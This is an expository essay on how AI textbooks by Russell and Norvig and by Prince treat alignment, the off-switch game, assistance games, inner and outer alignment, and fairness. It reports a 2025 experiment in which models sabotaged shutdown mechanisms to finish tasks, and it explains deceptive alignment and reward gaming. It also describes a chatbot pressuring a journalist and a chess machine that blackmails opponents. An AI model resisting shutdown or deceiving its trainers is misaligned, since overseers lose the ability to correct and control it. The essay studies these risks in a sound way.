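# How AI and Deep Learning Textbooks Treat Alignment, Safety and Societal Risk

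## The fixed-objective model and Russell's case against it

Artificial intelligence (AI) textbooks teach students to build systems that perceive, plan, learn and act. These systems can do harm by pursuing an objective nobody meant to give them, by being used for fraud or surveillance, or, in ordinary use, by putting people out of work or treating one group worse than another. Textbooks differ widely in how much they cover these harms. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers about the problem of wrong objectives. He and Peter Norvig returned to the problem in the fourth edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (AIMA, 2020). Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023) has a chapter on ethics. Several widely used machine learning textbooks have little or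 nothing on these subjects.

The difference matters because students often read these books early, and learn from them not only notation and solved problems but also which problems belong to the field. *It's time to get rid of the CEO* (Bomke, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 universities teach from AIMA. For many students, the book is their first serious account of the field. Russell's own AI course at Berkeley grew from 25 students in 1990 to over 900 by the time of *Human Compatible*.

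Textbooks cover the dangers of AI in three ways. A passing mention names a danger in a sentence or a paragraph. A separate discussion gives it a section or a chapter, possibly a very good one, that a student can skip and still do every exercise. A technical method addresses the danger through a definition, a theorem or an algorithm that the student learns to apply to new cases. The first edition of AIMA, from 1995, ended with a thin separate discussion called "What If We Do Succeed?", which raised good and bad outcomes and, Russell recalls, came to no firm conclusion. The techniques in the earlier chapters still took the objective as given.

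### The standard model

A route planner shows what "taking the objective as given" means. The programmer supplies a map, a cost for each stretch of road and a goal, such as the railway station. The program then searches for the route there with the lowest total cost.

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the programmer instead writes a reward, a number the system receives after each step. A cleaning robot might get 1 point for every piece of dirt it picks up. The algorithm looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

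The designer of a spam filter picks a loss function rather than a goal or rewards. The loss function measures the model's error on each labelled email as a number, and training adjusts the model until the average loss is small.

In all of these cases, someone outside the machine sets the objective before the technical work starts. Russell calls this scheme the standard model and finds it in fields far beyond AI. Control engineers minimise a cost function, economists design policies to maximise welfare or profit, and statisticians minimise expected loss. The model rests on a definition of intelligence under which machines are intelligent insofar as their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. Russell accepts the parallel definition for humans, who are entitled to their own objectives, but thinks it was a mistake to extend it to machines. He proposes instead that machines are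 *beneficial* insofar as their actions can be expected to achieve our objectives.

### Four premises and three principles

Russell does not number the steps of the argument, but they come to four premises:

1. People build machines to achieve objectives that people supply.
2. People can rarely specify a real-world objective completely and correctly.
3. The more capable the machine, the more damage it does with a wrong objective.
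4. After deployment, people cannot simply reset the machine and try again.

If all four hold, progress within the standard model makes matters worse, because the failure consists of optimising a flawed objective well. Russell therefore writes that the danger lies in succeeding "too well". The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning in 1960, after watching Arthur Samuel's draughts program outplay its creator. He wrote that people had better be sure of the purpose they put into a machine they cannot effectively interfere with.

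Russell's favourite illustration is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got his wish, which extended to his food and family. The cleaning robot has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it earns a point per piece of dirt, it scores best by tipping its bag out on the floor and starting again. Russell's argument concerns a worse case than Midas's, because in Ovid's telling the god relents and lets the king wash the gift off in a river, while the fourth premise rules out such a reversal. The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence King Midas Problem* quotes Russell on the "potential irreversibility" of deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who chose its objectives.

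The gorilla problem is about power, since gorillas survive at the discretion of a more intelligent species, whether or not that species means them harm. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues without the analogy that intelligence gives humans power over other species, and that humans intend to build systems more intelligent than themselves, so they must work out how to keep power over something more powerful than they are. Russell's remedy depends on the one point where the analogy fails, which is that gorillas did not get to design the more intelligent species.

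The remedy consists of three principles, which Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, restates from the book:

- The machine's sole objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
- The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell's alternative depends mainly on the machine's uncertainty about what people want, but that uncertainty matters only if the machine can find out more. Suppose a booking program puts a 60 per cent chance on its user wanting a window seat and 40 per cent on an aisle seat. If it can never learn more, it should book the window. Averaging over the possible preferences has given it a single fixed objective, and Russell concedes that the uncertainty then makes no difference. If the program can ask, however, this averaging is no longer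 valid. Say a satisfied user is worth 1 and a disappointed one 0. Booking at once is then worth 0.6 on average, while asking first is worth 1 minus the annoyance of the question. For Russell, therefore, the two models differ because information about preferences can flow from people to the machine while it is running. The formal version of his model is the assistance game. One result about it, from the off-switch game, is that an uncertain machine has reason to let a person stop it.

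Inferring preferences from behaviour is hard. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that someone who lost at chess through a mistake had wanted to lose. Preferences also change with experience, and Russell admits that a machine might quietly shape people to want what is easy to supply. Choosing which possible preferences the machine should consider at the start is also difficult. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) highlights Russell's example of a person who values a paperclip at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. A machine could not learn this pattern unless it was among the possibilities considered, but if those included every conceivable pattern, the machine would learn almost nothing general.

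### How the premises hold up

The premise that people supply a machine's objective fairly described engineering practice for most of AI's history. Language models fit it less well because they learn to imitate text before anyone sets them a task, as discussed in more detail below.

The best objection on specification comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal would have to understand that it was causing problems for the people who set the goal. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article based on a chapter of the book, Russell accepts that the machine would understand this but denies that it helps, because the machine has no reason to act on anything people left out of its objective. That reply is valid, but it depends on the first premise. It works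 against a machine whose objective somebody wrote down separately from everything the machine later learned. It applies less well to a system that picks up its goals and its knowledge of people from the same data, where knowing what people meant might shape what the system pursues. Russell also concedes that the standard model is fine where people can state their objectives in full within the machine's range of action, as in a board game.

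Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the psychologist Steven Pinker dispute the claim about capability. They see no reason why an intelligent machine would want to survive or to rule unless someone built in those drives. Russell answers that the drives arise as subgoals even if nobody builds them in. A machine told to fetch coffee cannot do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on, and the same is true of almost any other objective.

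The inference holds only if the machine plans over time and represents its own shutdown as a possible event, a condition that Russell's phrasing tends to hide. A spam filter minimises a loss but has no subgoal of avoiding shutdown, however accurate it gets. The premise therefore holds for capable planners acting in the world, which are the machines Russell worries about, but not for everything that fits the standard model.

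The objection Russell hears most often to the claim that there is no second try is that people can just switch the machine off. Russell replies that a superintelligent machine will have thought of that. This is true, but many weaker machines will come first, and engineers can withdraw, study and retrain them. The dispute is therefore about whether failures in weak systems teach people enough about strong ones. Pinker trusts the safety culture of advanced societies to ensure that they do. Russell points to Chernobyl and Fukushima, and adds that a safety culture consists of people pointing out ways for things to fail. Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, once compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That objection is much less convincing now that companies are spending vast sums on what Ng thought remote.

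### The social media example

Russell's main evidence that wrong objectives already do large-scale harm is the algorithm that chooses posts on social media. Designers typically set it to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. It can do this by finding what the user likes, but also by changing the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. Russell argues that people with extreme political views are more predictable. He lists a resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of NATO among the algorithm's consequences.

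The mechanism is sound in theory. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a US Senate subcommittee, Russell (2023) cites theoretical analysis and simulations in which recommender systems learn to manipulate users, and complains that the companies' secrecy prevents large experiments on real platforms. The incentive to manipulate exists only if the algorithm optimises over many visits. An algorithm that only maximises the chance of the next click gains nothing from making users more predictable later, though it may still change them by accident.

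The political outcome is disputed. A 2020 Slate Star Codex review objected that one study had found no increase in support for right-wing populism from social media use. It also cited studies of YouTube that had found no general drift towards radical content, though it added that older versions of the algorithm may have been worse. The review reported a negative correlation between online media use and right-wing populism, but warned readers not to put much trust in correlations.

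Studies of that kind cannot show what years of click-maximising might do to an electorate, but they do not support a claim as large as the one in the book's first chapter. Russell is more careful in the later *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he writes that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation.

### Do language models fit the standard model?

Developers train a chatbot in phases. They first train a network to predict the next word in a very large body of text, where the loss is large if the network gave the actual word a low probability. They then train it on sample conversations written by people, so that it tends to answer questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare several answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to score answers so that the further answer A's score is above answer B's, the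 more likely raters are to prefer A. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a program checks the answer and assigns the reward.

Each phase, taken alone, clearly fits the standard model, in which somebody fixes a loss or a reward and an algorithm optimises it. It is much less clear whether the finished chatbot pursues a fixed objective. The developers trained it to predict the next word, but it need not pursue that objective in use. Later writers divide this gap into outer and inner alignment.

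Russell added an afterword to *Human Compatible* in 2023 to cover developments since the first printing, and his testimony that year covers what goals language models might have. He argues that people write to persuade, sell, win office or find a spouse, and that a network trained to imitate their words may pick up such goals as modes of writing, which a turn in the conversation can trigger. His example is the Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney and spent pages urging the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. On this account, the situation is worse than the King Midas problem, because everyone at least knew what Midas had wished for. The Sydney transcript is weak evidence for internal goals, since imitating romantic fiction would produce much the same text, and Russell says nobody knows what goals such models have.

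New Savanna's *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023) gives a partial transcript of a talk in which Russell considers whether imitating humans could align a machine by luck. He says it depends on the kind of goal the machine acquires. Some goals are common, such as the wish to mitigate climate change, and everyone gains if a machine acquires them. Others are indexical, meaning that they refer to whoever holds them. A person who wants to drink coffee, or to rule, has no use for a robot that wants to do the same.

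RLHF seems to meet part of the critique. Nobody has to write down what a good answer is, because the reward model infers it from human judgements, much as the third principle requires. In a footnote to the testimony, Russell calls RLHF a special case of assistance games. It is a restricted case because the raters' judgements stop at some point, the developers usually train the chatbot against the resulting scores as if they were the true objective, and the chatbot has no built-in uncertainty about whether the scores are right. An answer that merely impresses raters scores as highly as one that helps. A chatbot in use does take instructions and corrections, and may ask what the user meant, so it still receives information about preferences. But it lacks Russell's guarantee that it defers *because* it is uncertain. He told the senators that RLHF reduces the frequency of bad answers without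 bringing it to zero, and compared such methods to a reactor that leaks continuously.

His more recent proposals depend less on settling what a language model's objective is. In an interview with Handelsblatt (2026), Russell said that developers should have to prove their systems safe, but conceded that "safe" is hard to define for such general systems. He proposed behavioural red lines instead, under which a system must not copy itself without human permission, pose as a human or advise terrorists on biological weapons. A regulator could apply such rules to a route planner or a chatbot without knowing what either one is optimising. His underlying fear has not changed, and a month later he said in The Jakarta Post's *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* (2026) that AI systems might take control with human civilisation as "collateral damage".

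## Value alignment and safety in Russell and Norvig's textbook

Russell grew more concerned about the dangers of AI between the third and fourth editions of AIMA. He recalls that when the third edition appeared, most of the people who thought superhuman AI might be bad were outside the field. By 2013 he thought this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. The fourth edition reflects his change of view, but far more in its opening chapter than in the techniques presented in later chapters.

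### The first three editions

The first edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* closed with an inconclusive section titled "What If We Do Succeed?". In the preface to the second edition (2003), they promised a last part on philosophical and ethical implications. The third edition (2009) keeps a short final section on success and covers the dangers in section 26.3, "The Ethics and Risks of Developing Artificial Intelligence". Section 26.3 takes up six of the book's more than a thousand pages, and the subject is absent from the preface's list of major changes.

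Section 26.3 of the textbook lists six risks from AI. According to the blog post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* (2011), five of them get a paragraph or two each: lost jobs, too much or too little leisure, a lost sense of being unique, undesirable uses of AI, and a loss of accountability. The sixth, the end of the human race, gets 3.5 pages.

Russell and Norvig describe three ways an AI system might cause harm. It might misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system wrongly detects an attack and launches a counterattack. It might have the wrong utility function. For example, a machine told to minimise human suffering would do best to kill everyone, since people find ways to suffer even in paradise. Finally, the system might learn to behave in ways nobody intended, which they call the most serious case.

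Russell and Norvig had therefore already described the problem of wrong objectives in their own words, but as one item among several. Much of the rest reports other people's ideas. The "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, and the example of a chess program that endangers society comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. The advice to design friendliness in from the start comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), MIRI welcomed the mainstream attention.

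One argument in those pages foreshadows the fourth edition. Russell and Norvig argued that a fixed utility function cannot stay right, because values change, and a powerful AI with the prevailing morals of 1800 would be fighting today to bring back slavery. But a machine free to revise its own values might reason that, since people kill insects for having primitive brains, it may kill people, whose brains are primitive next to its own. They offered no algorithm for resolving this dilemma.

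### What changed in the fourth edition

The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) moves the value alignment problem up to the first five pages, and Russell and Norvig now argue the case themselves. In section 1.1.5, "Beneficial machines", they define the problem as making the objective people put into a machine match their true preferences.

The textbook's main example is a self-driving car. The objective of arriving safely is incomplete, because every road carries some risk from other drivers, and a car that put safety strictly first would never leave the garage. Somebody has to decide how much risk a journey is worth, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake for its passenger's comfort. Russell and Norvig think such questions are hard to answer in advance.

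The objective of a chess machine seems much easier to specify than the car's, because the game supplies it, but it can become unsafe if the machine can act beyond the board. Such a machine might blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to make rustling noises while the opponent is thinking, or hijack extra computing power. The car's designers cannot write down the right trade-offs even for ordinary driving, whereas the chess objective was adequate until the machine gained new ways of winning. Judging whether an objective is safe therefore requires knowing what the machine can do.

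Section 1.5 adds the gorilla problem, the King Midas problem and Alan Turing's 1951 warning that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Russell and Norvig reply that people design AI, rather than receiving it as a black box from outer space, so a loss of control would be a design failure.

In the preface to the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig write that they no longer assume the objective is fixed and known to the machine. *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of lecture slides by Russell, draws the same contrast. In the first three editions people give the machine its objective, while in the fourth the objective is a latent variable, which the machine cannot observe and has to infer from what people do.

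Russell and Norvig are more candid in Chapter 1, where they admit that almost all of the edition's technical material still reflects the standard model and call this "perhaps unfortunate". They then direct readers to the exceptions. The table lists where these appear in the US edition and in the Global Edition, which numbers some chapters differently.

| Subject | US edition | Global Edition |
|---|---|---|
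| Risks and benefits of AI | 1.5, pp. 31–34 | 1.5, pp. 49–52 |
| Unknown preferences, including the off-switch game | 16.7, pp. 553–557 | 15.7, pp. 543–547 |
| Assistance games | in chapter 18 | in chapter 17 |
| Apprenticeship and inverse reinforcement learning | 22.6, pp. 812–815 | 23.6, pp. 863–866 |
| The ethics of AI | 27.3, pp. 986–1005 | 28.3, pp. 1037–1056 |

The chapter and section numbering of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* can confuse a class. The Global Edition moves a chapter on probabilistic programming and adds one on knowledge in learning, so it has no section 16.7. The chapter list on Pearson's US page for the book omits computer vision, so it numbers the ethics chapter 26. Pearson was still selling the fourth edition as the current one in July 2026, and there is no sign of a fifth.

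The four sections with page numbers in the table take up about 30 of the 1,022 pages before the appendices. Nearly two-thirds of those pages belong to the ethics section, 27.3, which is three times as long as the third edition's version. It covers lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance and privacy, fairness and bias, trust and transparency, the future of work, robot rights, and AI safety. Most of this is material for discussion. *Philosophy, Ethics, and Safety*, a set of course slides that appears to follow the section, lists a dozen common principles, such as respecting privacy and avoiding concentration of power, and asks students which they find most important.

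The book gives much less space to alignment techniques. Sections 16.7 and 22.6 total seven pages, and the discussion of assistance games adds a few more. A student who works through the chapters on search, planning and reinforcement learning will spend nearly all of that time on problems whose objective is already given. The preface fairly describes how Russell and Norvig now define the field, but chapter 1 better describes what the book teaches people to do.

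Russell's slides use photo labelling to illustrate how much rewriting remains, even for ordinary tasks. Designers typically train a classifier to minimise a loss that counts every mistake as equally bad, so labelling a person as a gorilla is treated as no worse than confusing two kinds of chair. Russell would have the system start out uncertain about how bad each mistake is. It would label the safe cases, answer "don't know" to the others and ask people for more guidance.

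### The off-switch game

Section 16.7.2, "Deference to Humans", presents the edition's best-known safety result, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues published in 2017 as the off-switch game. In the textbook's version, Robbie, a robot, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet, a busy woman.

Let u be the value of the booking to Harriet, with 0 for no booking. Harriet knows u, but Robbie has only a probability distribution over it. Robbie wants whatever is best for Harriet and has three options:

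- Booking at once is worth the average of u, written E[u].
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Proposing the booking and waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)], because Harriet lets it go ahead if u is positive and switches Robbie off if u is negative.

For any u, max(u, 0) is at least as large as both u and 0. The same holds for the averages, so E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0), and waiting is never worse than the alternatives. The advantage of waiting over booking at once is E[max(−u, 0)], the average harm that Harriet's veto prevents. This advantage is zero only if Robbie is certain the booking will not hurt her.

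Russell gives a numerical example of this in *Human Compatible*. Suppose Robbie thinks u is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to +60. Booking at once is worth 10, the midpoint of that range. If Robbie waits, there is a 60 per cent chance that Harriet approves, and the booking is worth 30 on average when she does. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Doing nothing is worth 0.

The incentive to wait shrinks as Robbie grows more confident. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through a case where u lies between −10 and +90. Booking at once is then worth 40 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the gain from waiting falls from 8 to 0.5.

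This makes the assumption that asking has no downside more important than it looks. If interrupting Harriet loses her 1 point, Robbie should still ask in the first case but not in the second. The proof also assumes that Harriet knows what the booking is worth to her and decides accordingly, that Robbie hears her answer correctly, and that she can stop the booking before it does any harm.

### Assistance games and inverse reinforcement learning

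An assistance game extends the idea beyond a single yes-or-no decision. A person and a robot act in the same environment and share one payoff, which in the basic version only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible payoffs and updates it as it watches the person act. Mathematically, the person's preferences become a hidden part of the state of the world, so a programmer can use existing methods for planning with incomplete information.

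Russell illustrates this with paperclips and staples. Suppose Harriet values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents, while Robbie thinks any split of a dollar between the two is equally likely. Harriet moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

If Harriet considers only her own move, she makes two staples, worth $1.02. Robbie concludes that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and makes 90 more, for a total of $46.92. In the assistance game she makes one of each, giving up 2 cents. Somebody with a strong preference would not have done that, so Robbie infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 more of each, for a total of $51.00.

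Harriet's choice works as a signal because Robbie knows she is choosing with Robbie in mind. With these payoffs, Harriet does best by making one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 45 and 55 cents to her, and Robbie can work that out too. Nobody has to program in what each choice means, since that follows from both players doing their best in the game.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the subject of section 22.6, covers only the inference of a reward from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning produces behaviour from a given reward. For example, a program might watch an expert driver and estimate how the driver weighs speed against comfort. Russell explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that this differs from an assistance game mainly in that the expert behaves as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game the person may teach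 the machine, and the best way to do so can be an action that would be wasteful for someone working alone.

Both methods need some account of how preferences produce behaviour. Chapter 27 discusses two difficulties. Preferences are hard to infer from choices because the human mind is complicated, and people may not have consistent preferences, either individually or as a group. Russell's slides cite a partial answer for groups. If everyone has the same beliefs about the future, any policy that cannot be changed to help one person without hurting another maximises some weighted sum of their preferences. Andrew Critch, Russell and Nishant Desai showed that when beliefs differ, the weights shift over time towards the people whose predictions come true. Neither result determines what the starting weights should be.

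### How far the deference result goes

In chapter 1, Russell and Norvig write that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective". That overstates what section 16.7.2 proves. Uncertainty alone is not enough even inside the game, because if Robbie is sure that u lies between 10 and 60, it is uncertain about Harriet's preferences but gains nothing by waiting. Outside the game, a designer could give the same incentive to a machine that is certain of everything by rewarding it for being off.

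In Russell and Norvig's defence, the sentence refers readers to a later chapter, and rewarding a machine for being off is a poor alternative because, as Benavoli and colleagues note in the paper discussed below, a machine that prefers to have its shutdown button pressed will try to get it pressed. Russell is more careful in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he claims only a "non-negative" incentive.

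Neth disputes the other half of the claim, that uncertainty is sufficient. Suppose Harriet's answer is wrong with probability ε, because Robbie mishears her or because she is lying or deceiving herself. When u runs from −10 to +90, waiting is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so booking at once is better if ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. When u runs from −40 to +60, the threshold is about 31 per cent. The more confident Robbie is that booking is right, the less error it takes to make waiting the worse choice.

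Neth accepts that Robbie is right to overrule an unreliable answer when Robbie has good grounds for confidence, provided the robot's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to avoid having to specify Harriet's preferences correctly, and specifying the right starting beliefs about them is presumably just as hard. In one of Neth's examples, a robot confident in its plan to stop climate change goes ahead without asking and permanently turns the sky orange.

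Neth also questions whether a machine will always choose to learn. The argument for deference resembles Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. The theorem holds for an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case can rationally avoid evidence that might mislead them. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic machine might be uncertain whether it can do it.

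This objection is weaker than the one about wrong answers. Designers can decline to build machines that are risk-averse in this way, though Neth considers that a real drawback, since many people are risk-averse and may want machines that reflect it. The argument from imperfect updating shows that a machine would refuse to learn in some situations, but not that such situations are common. Neth replies that a single refusal could be catastrophic, and that those who want a proof of safety have to rule it out.

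Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach a more favourable conclusion about uncertainty. In their version, the robot learns from a record of the person's choices and then decides whether to defer. They prove that it always stays under the supervision of a perfectly rational person. If the person makes mistakes, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants.

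In the hotel example, suppose Robbie replaces its distribution over the booking's value with a single best guess of 10, and knows that Harriet sometimes errs. Waiting for her decision can then only lose value, because she might wrongly refuse. If the best guess is −10, waiting is worse than doing nothing, because she might wrongly approve. A robot with a single best guess therefore never has reason to consult a fallible person. Standard neural networks produce single guesses, which the paper treats as a drawback of using them for this purpose.

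The two papers are compatible on deference. Benavoli and colleagues show that a robot in the game must be uncertain to defer to fallible people, and Neth shows that uncertainty does not guarantee deference. The papers differ more on honesty. Benavoli and colleagues find that the person has no incentive to lie in the variants they study, while Neth expects people to mislead machines for strategic reasons. In the game, the robot works for one person and has the same goals as that person, so a lie would only hurt the liar. Someone who shares a robot with other people might well gain by exaggerating.

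Benavoli and colleagues propose two further changes. The first is to let people say that they cannot compare two options, because someone forced to choose may choose differently next time and look irrational to the robot. The second is to give shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh disobeying them. This rule is closer to the red lines Russell now favours than to a machine that defers because it is unsure. Taken literally, however, it would have the robot sacrifice any amount of useful work to make disobedience slightly less likely.

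None of these repairs addresses inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective its developers trained it on. The theorem assumes that the robot's objective is already to do what is best for Harriet and that it reasons correctly about its own uncertainty. Russell can answer that he is describing how people ought to build machines, and that a machine built that way would have the right objective from the start. But developers do not build language models that way, and Neth concedes that nothing in the models' architecture obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility.

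Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which several 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most models resisted more often when the experimenters put the instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and should normally take precedence over the user's. The experiment does not refute the theorem, because nobody had given these models Robbie's aim or his uncertainty, but it shows that developers cannot assume training will produce either.

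## Value alignment and ethics in Prince's Understanding Deep Learning

Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Dalhousie University, essentially wrote chapter 21 of *Understanding Deep Learning* (Prince, 2023), "Deep learning and ethics", and Prince reworked it for engineers. Russell and Norvig, by contrast, wrote about ethics themselves. Prince told RBC Borealis, an AI research institute where he had been a research director, that the idea of writing about ethics intimidated him and that his editor encouraged him to expand on it.

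LaCroix and Prince want to start conversations about subjects that philosophers and social scientists have already studied, rather than give advice on being more ethical. They begin with value alignment, go on to intentional misuse and wider social effects, and then criticise one research project in detail. In the last part, they argue that science cannot be free of values and that responsible research is a collective action problem. Most of the book's earlier chapters teach students to minimise a given loss, as in Russell's standard model, but here students have to ask whether that loss was the right one.

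### Outer and inner alignment

LaCroix and Prince give three reasons why alignment is hard. People struggle to define their values completely and correctly, to encode those values as a model's objective, and to ensure that the model learns to pursue that objective. For example, a company that wants software to pick good employees must decide what "good" means and then find something measurable, such as past performance ratings. Even then, the model may predict the ratings from something that was only correlated with ability in the training data.

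The outer alignment problem is a mismatch between the loss function and what people want. LaCroix and Prince imagine a chess agent that is rewarded for capturing pieces and may therefore draw many games it should have won. Prince suggests the same reward in chapter 1 as one way to train a chess program. If the only reward comes at the end of the game, the program must work out which of its many moves mattered. Rewarding captures provides feedback much sooner, but capturing pieces isn't the goal of the game. A designer might therefore knowingly choose a flawed objective because it is easier to learn from.

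LaCroix and Prince define the inner alignment problem as keeping a system's behaviour from diverging from the intended objectives even when the loss function is well specified. They write that this can fail if the learning algorithm misses the global minimum, the lowest loss the model can reach, or if the training data are unrepresentative.

LaCroix and Prince cite Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), whose *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* uses "inner alignment" more narrowly. Hubinger and colleagues consider networks that are themselves optimisers, which search through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the network. For them, inner alignment is the problem of matching that internal objective to the training objective. A simple spam filter that misses a new kind of spam has an inner alignment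 problem in LaCroix and Prince's sense but not in the narrower sense, because it has no internal objective.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that earns 1 point for reaching the door of a maze. Every door in training happens to be red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things score the same. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the second agent may find the red objects as skilfully as the first finds the door.

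LaCroix and Prince's definition covers the maze, since mazes with only red doors are unrepresentative. But it does not distinguish a system that performs badly from one that performs well at the wrong task, and the latter can do more damage as it becomes more capable. The two also need different remedies. Better optimisation would not help in the maze, where both agents already score perfectly. In chapter 20, Prince describes large networks as having many global minima, which give the same outputs on the training examples but different outputs between those examples.

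More varied mazes would help, but they might not prevent what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a system with some other goal works out the training objective and pursues it only as a means to that goal. Such a system could score well on varied data too. The broader definition does have a practical advantage because students can apply it by watching what a system does, while the narrower one depends on which algorithm the network is running internally, which is hard to establish.

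### Alignment as delegation

LaCroix and Prince also describe alignment as a principal-agent problem, the economic term for what can go wrong when one party (the principal) gets another (the agent) to act on its behalf. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) gives the example of ordering groceries online. The customer wants fresh food, but the grocer may want to get rid of stock that is about to expire, and the customer cannot watch the grocer choose. Their objectives conflict, and the grocer knows more than the customer.

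In chapter 21, LaCroix and Prince treat bias as a case of misspecified objectives and opacity as an information gap. They distinguish between knowing a system's algorithm, knowing how its code implements that algorithm, and knowing what happened in a particular run. They judge GPT-3 transparent only in the first sense and GPT-4 in none. Even full transparency would not explain a decision, because nobody can understand billions of parameters by inspecting them.

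A method called LIME partly remedies this by explaining individual decisions, though not the whole network. It runs the network on inputs similar to the one in question and fits a simple model to the outputs, giving the closest inputs the most weight. For a rejected loan application, LIME might show that a slightly higher income would have changed the result.

A student can use the principal-agent account to see the chess agent, a biased hiring model and an unexplained loan refusal as versions of the same problem, in which someone hands a task to a system whose aims or workings they cannot fully check. The account works less well when the people harmed are not the ones who delegated the task. A bank may get exactly the lending model it wanted while rejected applicants have good reason to call the model unfair, and specifying the bank's objective more carefully would not settle that dispute.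 LaCroix and Prince separate the technical question of how to encode values from the question of whose values to encode, but their diagram has only one human principal and one artificial agent.

LaCroix argues in the 2022 paper that information gaps are the main difficulty. If the principal knew everything the agent knew, it could write a contract that made the agent do what the principal wanted, even if their goals conflicted. LaCroix concludes that robust alignment requires language, because language is a uniquely powerful way to pass on information. The argument about contracts makes sense for a grocer, who wants to be paid, but a developer who fully understood a network's goals would still need a way to change them. Retraining might do it, but the inner alignment problem is that training may not produce the intended goals.

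In Russell's assistance games, the machine is the one that lacks information, and it has to learn what the person wants. The closest Prince's chapter 21 comes to this is a brief mention of a voting system that learns from people's answers to moral dilemmas.

### Why fairness criteria conflict

An obvious way to make a model fair is to remove race or gender from its inputs. LaCroix and Prince explain that this fails because other inputs carry the same information, as a home address often does for race. They suggest defining fairness mathematically instead, and give a criterion called separation. If y is the true outcome, ŷ the model's prediction and a the person's group, separation requires

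Pr(ŷ | y, a) = Pr(ŷ | y).

Separation requires that, among people with the same true outcome, predictions do not depend on the group. LaCroix and Prince mention that equally intuitive definitions of fairness can contradict one another, but do not work through a case. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In both groups, its model approves 80 per cent of those who would repay a loan and 10 per cent of those who would not, so it satisfies separation.

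| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, approved | 40 | 16 |
| Applicants who would default | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, approved | 5 | 8 |
| Total approved | 45 | 24 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 89% | 67% |

An approval is therefore much more reliable in group A. If b is the share of applicants who would repay, T the approval rate among them and F the approval rate among the others, then the share of approved applicants who would repay is bT / (bT + (1 − b)F). Even when T and F are the same in both groups, this share still depends on b. If the model approves any applicants who would repay, the share can be equal across the groups only if b is also equal or the model never approves anyone who would default.

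The bank could bring group B up to 89 per cent by approving only 2 of its 80 defaulters. But defaulters in group A would then be four times as likely to get a loan as those in group B, which violates separation. A third criterion, demographic parity, requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. The original model fails that too, because it approves 45 per cent of group A and 24 per cent of group B. No classifier can satisfy all three criteria when the groups' underlying rates differ, as Rudzicz tells students in *M57*, a data science course module at Dalhousie.

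Separation can also be hard to achieve. A tutorial from RBC Borealis, which calls the criterion equality of odds, gives a loan example in which credit scores predict repayment better for one group than for the other. No choice of approval thresholds equalises the error rates. Adding enough random noise to the more accurate scores makes equal rates possible, but leads to worse decisions about the people in that group.

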